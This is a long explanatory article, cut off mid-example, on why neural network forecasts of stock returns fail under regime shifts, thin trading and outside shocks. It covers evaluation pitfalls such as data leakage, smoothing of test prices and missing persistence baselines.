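# Why neural forecasts of stock prices fail: regime shifts, thin trading and outside shocks

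## What neural price forecasters do and the three conditions that trouble them

A neural price forecaster is a computer model that takes the recent trading history of a stock or market index and estimates its next price or return. The return is the percentage change in price over a period, so a stock that closes at $100 on Monday and $102 on Tuesday has a Tuesday return of 2%. Researchers choose a flexible formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training program tunes them until the formula's outputs are close to what happened in past data. Two common designs are the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from the 1990s, and the transformer, which also underlies modern language models.

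Because the rule comes entirely from past data, it works only as far as the future resembles the past. Forecasts lose accuracy when the market starts to behave differently (a regime shift), when a stock trades so rarely that its recorded prices are out of date (thin trading), or when news from outside the stock's own history moves its price (an outside shock).

### One forecast from start to finish

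Suppose a model must forecast Wednesday's price on Tuesday evening. Its input is a window of the last 60 trading days, with the closing price and the number of shares traded for each day. Researchers choose the window's length. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) used five days, while *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025) tried windows from 5 to 512 days.

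A price of 150 and a volume of 40 million differ too much in size to be useful in the same formula, so the program first scales each variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Sitaula and Opitz calculated both figures from the training data alone, because a mean computed over the whole history would let later prices influence earlier forecasts. As a result, if the stock later trades far above its old range, the scaled inputs are larger than any in the training data.

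An LSTM then goes through the window one day at a time, oldest day first, and carries forward a list of numbers that serves as its memory. At each day it computes "gates", which are values between 0 and 1, and updates the memory:

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × candidate from today

A forget gate near 1 keeps the memory's previous contents, and an input gate near 0 keeps the current day's data out of it. A third gate controls how much of the memory passes into the day's output, and after the last day a weighted sum turns that output into the forecast. Older recurrent networks multiplied their memory at every step, and 60 multiplications by 0.9 shrink a quantity to about 0.2% of its size, so the early days of the window had almost no influence on how the parameters changed during training. The LSTM partly avoids this by updating its memory through addition.

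A transformer compares the days directly. It computes a score for how well each day in the window matches the latest one, and converts the scores into weights:

weight of day i = exp(score of day i) / sum of exp(score) over all days

The weights are positive and sum to one, and the forecast comes from a weighted average of learned summaries of the days. After a week of heavy selling, for example, the largest weights might fall on an earlier sell-off. A full transformer runs several of these comparisons in parallel, stacks them in layers, and adds a marker for each day's position because the scores alone ignore order. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, stress that the weights change with every window while the parameters that generate them stay fixed after training. A transformer can therefore treat calm and turbulent windows differently,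 but only in ways it learned from the training years.

During training, the program repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce a loss, usually the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. Under squared error, the best possible forecast is the average outcome given the inputs. When the inputs contain little information about tomorrow's return, that average is close to zero, so a well-trained model predicts almost no change in price.

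The last step is to trade on the forecast. An investor following one stock might buy it when the forecast return exceeds the cost of trading. Rahimikia and colleagues ranked all stocks by forecast return each day, bought the top tenth and sold short the bottom tenth (a bet that those would fall).

A model trained on one stock has little data, because ten years of daily prices yield about 2,500 returns. A time-series foundation model is instead pretrained on a very large collection of series, many of them unrelated to finance. Google's TimesFM was pretrained on about 100 billion data points, including search trends and Wikipedia page views. Users can give such a model a new stock's history and get a forecast without further training (zero-shot use), or they can fine-tune it by training it further on financial data. TimesFM cuts the history into patches of consecutive values. Amazon's Chronos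 divides each value by the average absolute value in the window and sorts the results into numbered bins, which it processes much as a language model processes words. By default, the bins end at about 15 times that average, so any more extreme value goes into the last bin and the model does not record its actual size.

Pretraining also makes testing harder because, as Chen and Wang note, the pretraining data may already contain the outcomes the model is supposed to predict.

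### How to measure a forecast

The simplest forecast to beat is the persistence forecast, which sets tomorrow's price equal to today's and so amounts to forecasting a return of zero. It also explains why a high price-level R², the share of variation in the price level that a forecast accounts for, is no evidence of skill: yesterday's price already lies close to today's. A stricter measure works on returns:

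return R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) / (sum of squared errors of a benchmark)

A value of zero means that the forecast and the benchmark were equally accurate, and a negative value means that the benchmark was more accurate. For individual stocks, Rahimikia and colleagues used a forecast of zero as the benchmark, because a single stock's historical average return is a noisy estimate. For the S&P 500 index, *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (Campbell and Thompson, 2008) used the index's average return up to the date of each forecast. This average is harder to beat than a forecast of zero whenever it is reliably above zero.

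Directional accuracy is the share of periods in which the forecast gets the sign of the return right. The right baseline for comparison can be higher than 50%, because if an index rises on 54% of days, a forecast of "up" every day scores 54%.

The Sharpe ratio measures trading performance as the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. For daily data, analysts multiply it by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year. A model can have a high Sharpe ratio even when its return R² is poor. CatBoost, a decision-tree method that Rahimikia and colleagues used as a demanding benchmark for the neural models, had a daily return R² between −0.25% and −0.03% on US stocks and a directional accuracy of about 51%, yet the portfolios built from its rankings had Sharpe ratios of 5.7 to 6.7. The portfolios use only the order of the forecasts,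 and small advantages add up over thousands of stocks. But those ratios leave out trading costs, which include fees, the gap between buying and selling quotes, and the price movement that an order itself causes. When the researchers charged trading costs of 40 basis points (0.40%), every model they compared had a negative Sharpe ratio.

All these measures need an out-of-sample test, on data later than anything used to fit, tune or select the model. The simplest test uses a single chronological split. Sitaula and Opitz trained on data from January 2006 to about September 2021, kept the last tenth for tuning, and tested on the next 966 trading days. With a single split, the gap between the training data and the test day keeps growing, so other researchers retrain the model during the test period. Rolling retraining moves the training window forward and drops the oldest data, while expanding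 retraining keeps it. Rahimikia and colleagues used an expanding window that started in 1990 and grew by a year before each of 23 test years. Keeping old data makes estimates steadier, but it also keeps patterns that may no longer hold.

### Why daily returns carry little signal

In an efficient market, prices already reflect the available information. If many traders could tell on Tuesday that a stock would rise on Wednesday, they would buy on Tuesday, and the price would rise then. The returns that remain predictable mostly either compensate investors for bearing risk or cost too much to exploit.

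One can put a ceiling on forecasting skill by splitting the return into the part that past data predict and the part that they do not. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, write it as

highest attainable return R² = variance of the predictable part / total variance of returns

No choice of network raises this ratio. Only better inputs can.

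If a stock's daily returns have a standard deviation of 2% and a model forecasts them with an R² of 1%, the predictable part of the returns has a standard deviation of 0.2%. The model's typical error is 1.99%, compared with 2% for a forecast of zero. If forecasts and returns are jointly normal with mean zero, the model gets the direction right on about 53% of days. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin equate the same R² with about 0.005 nats of information per forecast, which is less than a hundredth of a bit.

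A forecast with a small R² can look useless on a chart and still be worth a great deal of money. Campbell and Thompson showed that an R² should be judged against the squared Sharpe ratio of holding the asset. For US stocks since 1871, the monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.108, and its square is about 1.2%. A predictor with a monthly R² of 0.43% would therefore raise an investor's average return by roughly 0.43/1.2, or 36%, although part of the gain comes from taking more risk. Converted to daily data, the squared Sharpe ratio is only about 0.06%. By the same formula, a daily R² of 1% on the index would add about eighteen times the return the investor earned without it, before costs and with no limit on borrowing. Campbell and Thompson concluded that regressions with a large R² "would be too profitable to believe". If a paper reports a daily return R² of 10%, the figure is more likely to be a mistake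 than a real result.

A trained model usually falls short of the ceiling, because it has to estimate the predictable part from limited and noisy data. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, split the expected squared error accordingly:

out-of-sample error = estimation error + irreducible noise

The estimation error is the average squared gap between the model's forecast and the best possible forecast. When it exceeds the variance of the predictable part of returns, the R² for returns is negative even though returns are partly predictable.

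The size of the hidden signal is open to dispute. Chen and colleagues used the data's dimensions and the spread of the inputs to derive a lower bound of 20% or more on the true predictability of US market returns. The best machine-learning models reach 1% to 2% at a monthly horizon. By Campbell and Thompson's yardstick, 20% would be absurdly profitable. The two results can both hold only if the pattern is too complicated to learn from the available history. The 20% figure deserves some caution because the derivation assumes noise with a constant variance, whereas real markets alternate between calm and turbulent stretches. Whatever the signal's true size, an investor can use only the part that a model learns.

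### The three conditions

A regime shift is a change in the process that generates prices, so that past data describe the present less well. Suppose a software company's shares tended to recover within days of a fall during years of near-zero interest rates. A network trained on those years forecasts a gain after each drop. Then the central bank raises rates quickly, as happened in 2022, and one fall now tends to follow another. This is a concept shift, because the inputs look familiar but their relation to the next return has reversed. If the daily swings had instead doubled in size while the tendency to recover stayed the same, that would be a covariate shift, a change in the inputs alone. A covariate shift can still make the forecasts worse, because the network must extrapolate.

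A stock is thinly traded when it trades so rarely or in such small amounts that its recorded price is often out of date or moves with a single order. Suppose a small manufacturer's shares trade twice a week. The market drops 3% on Tuesday, but nobody trades the manufacturer's shares until Thursday, so their recorded return is zero for two days and then falls suddenly. A model could learn to predict that fall from Tuesday's market, but no one could have sold at the old price in between. Even when the shares do trade, their price may alternate between a buying quote of $9.90 and a selling quote of $10.10. The recorded returns then swing by about 2% with no change in what the company is worth, which is called bid–ask bounce. Researchers' rules for cleaning data also affect the recorded returns. Rahimikia and colleagues excluded the smallest 5% of companies in each country and filled each missing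 return with that day's median for the country, which keeps the data complete but gives the stock a return it never had.

An outside shock is a surprise that comes from outside the stock's own price history. Suppose oil jumps 15% overnight after an attack on a pipeline, and an airline opens 6% lower. The airline's last 60 days of prices and volumes may contain no sign of the attack, in which case a larger network given the same data would miss it too. Adding oil prices to the inputs would help with the opening fall only if the model could process the overnight move and trade before the airline's price adjusted. It might also help with any slower reaction over the following days.

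The conditions can overlap. If oil stays expensive for a year and the airline's shares begin to follow its price closely, the shock has become a regime shift.

### A worse model or a harder period

When forecast errors rise, the model may have got worse, or returns may have become harder for any forecaster to predict. Dividing the error into estimation error and noise helps distinguish the two. The figures below are invented for a stock whose average return is zero, and are in squared percentage points per day.

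| | Calm period | Harder period, same model | Calm period, worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the predictable part | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Irreducible noise | 0.98 | 3.98 | 0.98 |
| Estimation error | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Model's squared error | 0.99 | 3.99 | 1.02 |
| Squared error of a zero forecast | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Return R² | 1.0% | 0.25% | −2.0% |
| Highest attainable return R² | 2.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

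In the harder period the model's squared error quadruples, although its forecasts are as good as before. The worse model's error grows by only 3%, but it now loses to the zero forecast it used to beat. Someone who looked only at raw error would worry about the wrong case. Return R² is a better measure because it compares the model with a benchmark on the same days, but it also falls in the harder period because the same signal makes up a smaller share of a larger variance. A drop from 1% to 0.25% is therefore weak evidence against a model, while a drop below zero is stronger evidence.

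Turbulent years dominate a return R² pooled over many years because their squared returns are much larger. Rahimikia and colleagues instead computed R² for each calendar year and averaged the results, giving every year equal weight. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin think it plausible that the past carries more information about the next return during volatility shocks than in calm markets, so turbulence may not always make returns less predictable in relative terms.

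Chance also complicates the diagnosis, because a signal this small takes a long time to show. Campbell and Thompson found in their working paper *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample* that even a variable that truly predicts returns, with a constant coefficient, is quite likely to perform poorly out of sample for an extended period. A bad year may therefore occur without a regime shift. Comparing the old model with a freshly retrained one over the same days is more informative. If only the old one loses to the persistence forecast, outdated parameters are the likelier cause.

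## Audits of published accuracy

Showing that a forecaster lost accuracy in a crisis requires evidence that it was accurate beforehand. Many papers report neural networks that follow stock prices closely, but audits of this literature, most of them from 2025 and 2026, suggest that a model with no skill could have achieved many of the same scores. The published scores may therefore not be a sound baseline for measuring later failures.

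### Why a forecast without skill can score 0.99

The price-level R² compares a forecast's squared errors with those of a constant guess, the average price over the test period:

price-level R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared distances of the price from its average)

The persistence forecast's error on any day is that day's price change. If the average change is close to zero, dividing both sums by the number of days gives

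price-level R² of persistence = 1 − (variance of daily changes) / (variance of the price over the test period)

Suppose a stock's daily changes have a standard deviation of $2, and its price climbs steadily during the test year, giving the price a standard deviation of $20. Persistence scores 1 − 4/400 = 0.99. The next year, the daily changes are just as large, but the price has no trend and a standard deviation of only $4, so the score is 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. The forecast has no skill in either year. A researcher who saw the score drop might conclude that the model had broken down in a new regime, when only the spread of prices had changed.

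Charts of forecast against actual prices mislead in the same way. In *Stock price forecasting with Deep Learning*, Moudiki plotted persistence forecasts, which repeat the previous day's price, for four European indices and three US technology stocks. The forecast and actual lines nearly coincided on each chart. Moudiki then counted how often the two lines moved in the same direction, which for these forecasts means how often a rise followed a rise or a fall followed a fall. In the printed results, this happened on 44% to 49% of days, depending on the series.

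The obvious safeguard is to report the error of the persistence forecast next to the model's own. Theil's U2 does this in one number:

U2 = (model's root mean squared error) / (persistence forecast's root mean squared error)

The root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared error, so it is in the same units as the price. A U2 below 1 means the model was more accurate than persistence.

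Few researchers compare their price forecasts with a naive forecast. Reis, Serra and Gama (2025), in *The Role of Deep Learning in Financial Asset Management*, reviewed 612 papers from 2018 to 2023, of which 449 were about forecasting prices. Only 4% of the 449 included a naive forecast or Theil's U2. Without the papers on electricity prices, the share was 2.8%, or roughly nine papers. The examples listed in the review usually compare one network with another. Reis and colleagues conclude that the overall evidence supports deep learning as a valuable tool, but that is hard to accept for price forecasting when so few papers made the comparison that could have contradicted it.

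### An audit on the S&P 500

Sitaula and Opitz made the missing comparison for the next day's closing level of the S&P 500, one of the most popular forecasting targets. Their data run from 2006 to July 2025. Besides the index, the models used the VIX (a measure of expected volatility), the value of the dollar, the federal funds rate, unemployment, consumer sentiment and three technical indicators that summarise recent price movements. They fitted five linear regressions and 24 network configurations, made up of 12 LSTMs and 12 plain recurrent networks (RNNs), the older design without gates. They trained each network configuration 30 times from different random starting values, for a total of 720 networks.

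| Forecast | Average error (index points) | Standard deviation across runs | Correlation with actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 53.16 | – | 0.9973 |
| Best linear model (lasso) | 54.63 | – | 0.9971 |
| Best single-layer LSTM | 54.06 | 0.56 | 0.9972 |
| Best multi-layer LSTM | 54.41 | 0.50 | 0.9971 |
| Single-layer RNN (50 units) | 56.27 | 0.83 | 0.9970 |
| Best multi-layer RNN | 53.97 | 0.31 | 0.9972 |

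No linear model beat persistence, and neither did the average run of any network configuration. The correlations are too similar to separate the models, and squaring them gives a price-level R² of about 0.99 for every row. On daily changes in the index, the best single-layer LSTM has an R² of 1 − 54.06²/53.16², or −3.4%. The comparison even favours the networks slightly, because Sitaula and Opitz picked the best configuration in each family by its results on the test data.

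In another respect, the task was difficult for the networks. They had to predict the price level, so each one first had to learn to reproduce today's close, and any imprecision counted as error. The index also rose past 6,000 during the test, well above any value in the training data. A network that forecasts returns avoids both difficulties, since it can match persistence by predicting zero. Sitaula and Opitz recommend that future work forecast returns, volatility or direction. They did not test transformers.

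They also asked whether the gap to persistence could be luck. For this they averaged the forecasts of ten networks with different starting values, which cancels some of the randomness of training. The averaged LSTM had an error of 53.90 and the averaged three-layer RNN an error of 53.71, both still above 53.16. They then applied the Diebold–Mariano test, which starts from the difference in squared errors on each day:

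d = (model's squared error) − (persistence forecast's squared error)

Diebold–Mariano statistic = (average of d) / (standard error of that average)

The standard error allows for correlation between the differences in squared error on neighbouring days. If two forecasts are equally accurate, the test statistic falls between about −2 and 2 in 95% of samples. The mean difference was 79.5 squared index points for the averaged LSTM, with a statistic of 1.35 (p = 0.18), and 58.5 for the averaged RNN, with a statistic of 1.15 (p = 0.25). Both forecasts had larger mean squared errors than persistence, but neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level.

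The audit shows that claims of large gains on this task are unsupported, but it does not prove that the index is unpredictable, because the test is too weak to detect a signal of realistic size. The mean difference of 79.5 and the statistic of 1.35 imply a standard error of about 59, so a 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from roughly −36 to +195. Persistence had an average squared error of 2,826, so even after almost four years of test data, the averaged LSTM could still have a true mean squared error 1.3% below that of persistence. By Campbell and Thompson's yardstick, a daily edge of that size on the index would be extremely profitable.

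### How an error of 55 becomes 34

Sitaula and Opitz estimate that three common practices can together turn an actual error of about 55 index points into a reported error of about 34: smoothing the test prices, leaving out the persistence forecast and reporting only the best training run. The reported error would look like an improvement of more than a third over the true persistence error of 53.

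Smoothing has the largest effect. Wavelet denoising separates a price series into slow swings and faster fluctuations, shrinks the small, fast fluctuations towards zero and recombines the two. Researchers may reasonably train a network on smoothed prices if they test it on real ones. If they also smooth the test prices, they measure its accuracy on prices at which nobody traded. Sitaula and Opitz put the benefit at 10 to 20 index points.

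A simpler kind of smoothing, which replaces each day's price with the average of that price and its two neighbours, shows where the benefit comes from. The daily change in the smoothed price is one third of the sum of three daily changes in the original price. If the original changes are independent, the standard deviation of the smoothed change is the original divided by √3, and the error of the persistence forecast falls from 53 to about 31 points without any model. Successive smoothed changes also share two of their three original changes, which gives the smoothed series a momentum that the real one lacks and that a network can learn.

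Sitaula and Opitz's example is *A deep learning framework for financial time series using stacked autoencoders* (Bao, Yue and Rao, 2017), which combines wavelets, an LSTM and autoencoders, networks that compress their inputs. According to Jonathan Kinlay's *Quality Research vs. Poor Research*, Bao, Yue and Rao's main claim was a one-day-ahead accuracy of 90% to 95% on indices such as the S&P 500. If that means correctly predicting whether the index rises or falls, it corresponds to a daily return R² of about 90% or more, by the same calculation that links an R² of 1% to an accuracy of 53%.

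The code for this kind of model suggests how such numbers can arise. HackerNoon's *Can a Wavelet Transform & Stacked Auto-Encoders help improve a Long Short Term Memory predictor for Equity Indices?* points to a line that sets the smoothing threshold from the entire series, so later prices affect the smoothed value of every earlier day. Heavier smoothing makes the model appear more accurate.

Other ways of splitting a series into components have the same weakness. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) cites fifteen works from various disciplines that decomposed a whole series before dividing it into training and test data. Each new observation changes the components for earlier dates, so someone forecasting in real time would have had different inputs from those in the study. Repeating the decomposition in a moving window, with only the data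 available at each point, avoids the problem. Reis and colleagues tabulate twenty price-forecasting papers as examples, and nine of them use wavelets or a similar decomposition, but the table does not show which of the nine took this precaution.

Forecasts of a smoothed series should be compared with persistence on the same series, which also has a low error, as the three-day average illustrates. Leaving out the persistence forecast hides the effects of the other two practices but does not change a model's error, so the fall from 55 to 34 must come from smoothing and from reporting the best run. Sitaula and Opitz put the effect of reporting the best run at 1 to 3 points. Adding the range for smoothing gives a total of 11 to 23 points, so a fall of 21 is possible but near the top. They did not publish an experiment that applies the practices one at a time, so the figure of 34 is best treated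 as a rough estimate.

### Choosing the winner after the test

Training starts from random values, so two networks with the same design and data end up with different parameters. If the errors of 30 runs follow a normal distribution, the lowest lies about two standard deviations below the average. For the best single-layer LSTM in the S&P 500 audit, that would be 54.06 − 2 × 0.56, or about 52.9. If a paper reported only this run, the LSTM could appear to beat persistence. A similarly low error did occur among the 180 runs of single-layer RNNs, where the lowest was 52.99 although every configuration averaged above 56.

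Researchers can also mistake chance for predictive power when they pick the strongest of many inputs. In one set of simulations, *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) selects the strongest of 25, 100 or 200 candidate inputs and then checks it on later data. It measures strength by Z-score, the number of standard errors between the apparent effect and zero, and researchers usually call a score above 2 significant. In a simulated market with clustered volatility, the average winner's score rose from 2.29 with 25 candidates to 2.77 with 100 and 3.00 with 200, but on later data the scores were 0.78, 0.78 and 0.81. Pure noise gives an average absolute Z-score of 0.80, so the selected inputs did about as well on later data as noise would.

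In 2017 Zachary David's *Fitting to Noise or Nothing At All* examined a paper by Dixon, Klabjan and Bang, who had used a deep network to predict whether the prices of 43 futures would rise, fall or stay the same over the next five minutes. They reported an average accuracy of 42% and Sharpe ratios as high as 3.29. Their table of the most predictable contracts listed copper and four others. The accuracy shown for copper was the highest of ten results, whose median was about 33%, no better than guessing among three equally likely outcomes. According to David, the other four contracts did not trade, so a forecast of "no change" was almost always right. Thin trading can thus raise a model's measured accuracy, and anyone comparing active and inactive stocks has to check how often the prices moved.

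### Leakage, one source at a time

Smoothing over the whole series is one form of leakage, the use of information that would not have been available when the forecast was made. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Alpha Disappears*, measured several forms separately. They tested six kinds of model on 439 large US stocks and 186 large Chinese ones in each year from 2016 to 2024. Their clean procedure computed signals after the market closed, bought the top tenth of stocks at the next morning's opening price and charged trading costs of 0.05%. They then broke one rule at a time and recorded the change in the Sharpe ratio.

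The results below are for US stocks and forecasts five days ahead. Ridge regression is a linear regression that keeps its coefficients small.

| | LSTM | Transformer | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio with no leak | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.68 |
| Change if rolling statistics include the next three days | +4.67 | +9.19 | +19.43 |
| Change if the day's full price and volume record guides a purchase at that day's open | +4.26 | +6.09 | +21.65 |
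| Change if scaling uses the whole history | +0.01 | +0.38 | 0.00 |
| Change if the purchase takes place at the same close that produced the signal | +0.21 | +0.41 | −0.03 |

Both of the large leaks give the model specific facts about the days it is supposed to predict. Scaling over the whole history reveals only a mean and a standard deviation, and across the four nonlinear model families it changed the average Sharpe ratio by less than 0.1 in either market. It is still bad practice, and it may matter more in other studies. Zhang and colleagues used inputs such as 5-day and 20-day returns, which have no long-term trend. When the input is a price level, the mean of the whole history can reveal whether the price later rose.

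Without a leak, both neural networks did worse than ridge regression and a simple momentum rule, which ranked stocks by their past 20-day return and scored 0.49. Even these figures may be too high, because the stock lists did not fully track which companies belonged to each index at the time.

The damage also depends on how researchers divide the data. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, trained LSTMs to forecast daily temperatures and cut the series into input windows either before or after splitting it. Cutting first lets some training windows overlap the test period. This usually lowered the measured error by less than 5% with a single chronological split, but by up to 20.5% with ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the history serves once as test data. The same overlap arises with stock data, but the percentages may differ because temperatures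 follow the seasons and are much easier to forecast than returns.

### Long charts made of one-day forecasts

A forecast can also look better than it is because the model receives the true price after every step. In *StockBot 2.0*, Mohanty (2026) compared seven network designs on Apple and Microsoft shares, using prices from 2010 to 2020 and holding back the last fifth for testing. Networks that forecast one day ahead from the previous 60 days can produce a longer forecast in two ways. Recursive forecasting uses each forecast as an input for the next one, while teacher forcing uses the true price instead.

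Each point on a teacher-forced chart is a forecast for the next day, starting from the latest true price, even if the chart covers two years. If daily returns are independent with a standard deviation of 2%, a next-day forecast typically misses by about 2%. A forecast made 100 days in advance would typically miss by about 20%, because the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of days. A reader who mistakes the chart for a two-year forecast will therefore greatly overestimate the model's accuracy.

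Mohanty reports recursive and teacher-forced forecasts separately and describes teacher forcing, which gives the network true prices, as an upper limit on accuracy. But among the one-day networks, true prices reduced the error in only 4 of 14 comparisons. The LSTM's error for Apple was 0.256 with recursive forecasts and 0.306 with true prices. A persistence forecast, which repeats the last price, would normally improve a great deal if it received yesterday's true price, so these networks may not have learned even to copy the last price. Mohanty did not include a persistence forecast, which would have shown whether they had. The main finding, that a plain LSTM outperformed transformers, therefore does not establish whether either had any skill.

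### How common the errors are

The missing persistence forecast is the best-documented problem because of the count by Reis and colleagues. For leakage, the broadest recent count comes from a neighbouring field, the use of large language models in finance. In *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked 164 conference papers from 2023 to 2025. Only 26.8% acknowledged look-ahead bias, which is leakage of future information, including what a model learned about later events during pretraining. Only two papers (1.2%) discussed survivorship bias, which arises when researchers test only on companies that still exist.

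These percentages measure what researchers discuss, which only roughly indicates what they do. A study may avoid look-ahead bias without mentioning it, or mention it and still have it. Kong and colleagues did not count studies that smooth their test prices or report only their best run. Sitaula and Opitz call both practices frequent but give no count, so how common they are is unknown.

Short test periods also make it hard to tell whether a regime shift caused a model to fail. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting*, note that two widely used datasets, BigData22 and CIKM18, each cover about one year, and a third, ACL18, covers about two. They recommend testing over at least one full market cycle, with both rising and falling prices. If a model does well in one calm year and badly in the next, the first result may have been luck, in which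 case the drop in accuracy is not evidence that a change in the market hurt its forecasts.

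## Theory: what a regime shift costs a trained model

In real data nobody knows exactly when the market changed or by how much, so a drop in a model's score is hard to interpret. A theorist can instead assume a shift of known size and calculate how much error a trained model then makes.

### Three kinds of change

A forecasting problem has inputs x, such as recent returns or interest rates, and an outcome y, the next return. Coqueret and Laguerre (2025), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, split their joint distribution into two factors:

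probability of (x, y) = probability of x × probability of y given x

A concept shift changes the second factor, as in the earlier example of a software company whose shares stopped recovering from falls once interest rates rose.

In a covariate shift, only the first factor changes. From September 2011 to January 2015, the Swiss National Bank kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs, so a model of a Swiss watchmaker's shares trained on those years had few large currency moves to learn from. When the central bank dropped the limit, the franc jumped. Even if the shares responded to each 1% move as before, the model had to extrapolate from small moves to a huge one. A linear model may manage this, but a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees, cannot forecast a value outside the range of outcomes in its training data.

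A change in volatility alone does not change the best forecast. Suppose a drug company is waiting for a trial result and its daily swings double, while the average return for any given inputs stays the same. The existing model's forecasts are no worse than before, as in the harder period of the earlier table. Retraining becomes harder, however, because estimation error grows in proportion to the variance of the noise. When volatility doubles, a model needs four times as many days of data to estimate the same pattern equally well. In practice, the kinds of shift mix, because the inputs usually include past returns, which soon change when volatility jumps.

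### Why patterns change

Policy can change a market overnight, as the Swiss case illustrates, while the business cycle changes it more slowly. Investors usually demand more compensation for risk in a recession, so the same price-to-earnings ratio may go with a higher expected return than in a boom.

Once traders know about a pattern, competition among them removes it. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) followed 97 variables that academic papers had found to predict stock returns. Compared with the original sample period, portfolios built on these variables earned 26% less between the end of that period and publication, and 58% less after publication. Few traders could have learned of a pattern from the paper before it was published, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on how much of the original return came from mistaking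 chance for a pattern. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who traded on the published result.

Competition may explain less than that, because unpublished patterns found by mechanically searching company data have also lost about half of their returns after the sample period. The profits of LSTM strategies on US stocks also faded over the years, but the decline alone does not show the cause.

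### How much decay a model can survive

Coqueret and Laguerre derived the cost of outdated coefficients for linear regression. In the simplest case, the p inputs are uncorrelated, all the relevant ones are available, and the number of observations n is larger than p. With c = p/n, the error above that of the best possible forecast is

excess error = noise variance × c/(1 − c) + sum of squared changes in the coefficients

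More training data from the old regime shrink the first term towards zero but do nothing to the second.

Suppose the noise has a variance of 1, the predictable part of the return has a variance of 0.02, and a model estimates 10 coefficients from 2,000 days. The model's excess error is 0.005, compared with 0.02 for a forecast of zero. If every true coefficient then halves, the predictable variance drops to 0.005, which is also the new excess error of a zero forecast. The model's excess error rises to 0.010, with 0.005 from the original estimation error and 0.005 from the outdated coefficients. The model is now less accurate than a forecast of zero, although the pattern still exists and has the same sign. If the true coefficients had reversed sign instead, the model's excess error would be 0.085.

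With unlimited training data, a model that keeps its old coefficients predicts worse than a forecast of zero once the pattern has lost more than half its strength. McLean and Pontiff's average decline of 58% is past that point. But a portfolio built only by ranking stocks on such a pattern would still earn 42% of its original return before trading costs, because uniform decay doesn't change the ranking.

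### How far back to train after a break

The obvious remedy is to retrain on data from after the shift, but at first there is little of it. Pesaran and Timmermann's *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (2007) studies this problem. Adding data from before the break makes the estimates less noisy but biases them, and the best window balances the two effects.

The simplest case is estimating a stock's average daily return. Suppose daily returns have a standard deviation of 2%, the average changed by 0.1 percentage points at the break, and the window holds N days, of which n come from before it. In squared percentage points,

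expected squared error = 4/N + (n/N)² × 0.01

Sixty days after the break, a forecaster who uses only the new data has an expected squared error of 4/60, or 0.067. One who uses a very long history has an error close to 0.01, even though nearly all of the data come from the wrong regime. After 400 days, using only the new data gives an error of 0.01, and adding 400 days from before the break lowers it to 0.0075. In this example, adding more old data always lowers the expected error during the first 200 days after the break. After that, adding too much raises it. If the average had changed by 0.5 points, the threshold would be 8 days.

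A forecaster who correctly detects a regime shift may still do better by keeping the old data. Daily returns are so noisy that a modest bias from old data can cause less forecast error than training only on the small sample since the shift.

### An error bound with three terms

Pesaran and Timmermann took the forecasting model as given. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, let the choice of model vary too. Their bound, in a version revised in August 2026, covers any class of models that a researcher fits by minimising squared error over a window of past periods, as long as returns and forecasts stay within some limit M. With high probability and up to a constant factor,

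excess error ≤ misspecification + M² × estimation error + M² × distance between past and present

Misspecification is the excess error of the best model in the class. If heavy selling predicts a rebound only when volume is also high, a linear model without an interaction term misses part of the pattern no matter how much data it is trained on. A more flexible model class reduces this error.

Estimation error depends on how easily the better models in the class can fit random noise on the data in the window. For a linear model, it is at most proportional to the number of inputs divided by the number of observations. For more flexible classes, it often shrinks more slowly as observations are added. A longer window lowers it.

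The distance term is the largest gap between today's joint distribution of inputs and returns and that of any past period in the window. Capponi and colleagues measure this gap with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Lengthening the window adds older periods, so the distance term can only stay the same or grow.

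The bound is a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size. Take a stock with normally distributed daily returns and a standard deviation of 2%. If its expected return for given inputs flips from +0.1% to −0.1%, the distance between the old and new return distributions is about 0.04. If only its volatility doubles, the distance is about 0.32, although the best forecast has not changed. The bound's values are also far too large to take literally. If daily returns stay within 10%, the distance term for the flipped signal is 100 × 0.04 = 4 squared percentage points, while a forecast of zero has an excess error of only 0.01.

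Because an upper bound this loose could exaggerate the danger, Capponi and colleagues also proved a lower bound. Across all environments in which past distributions lie within a distance V of the present one, no method of learning from the past data can guarantee a worst-case error below the same three components, including one of order V. A better network design cannot remove this worst-case error. Test-time adaptation, which updates a small part of a model from recent inputs, can help only as far as those inputs carry information about the new regime. A particular shift, such as the doubling of volatility above, may add much less error than the worst case.

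### A worked example

Capponi and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with an artificial market in which one observation arrives per period:

return = slope × x + γ × sin(2πx) + noise

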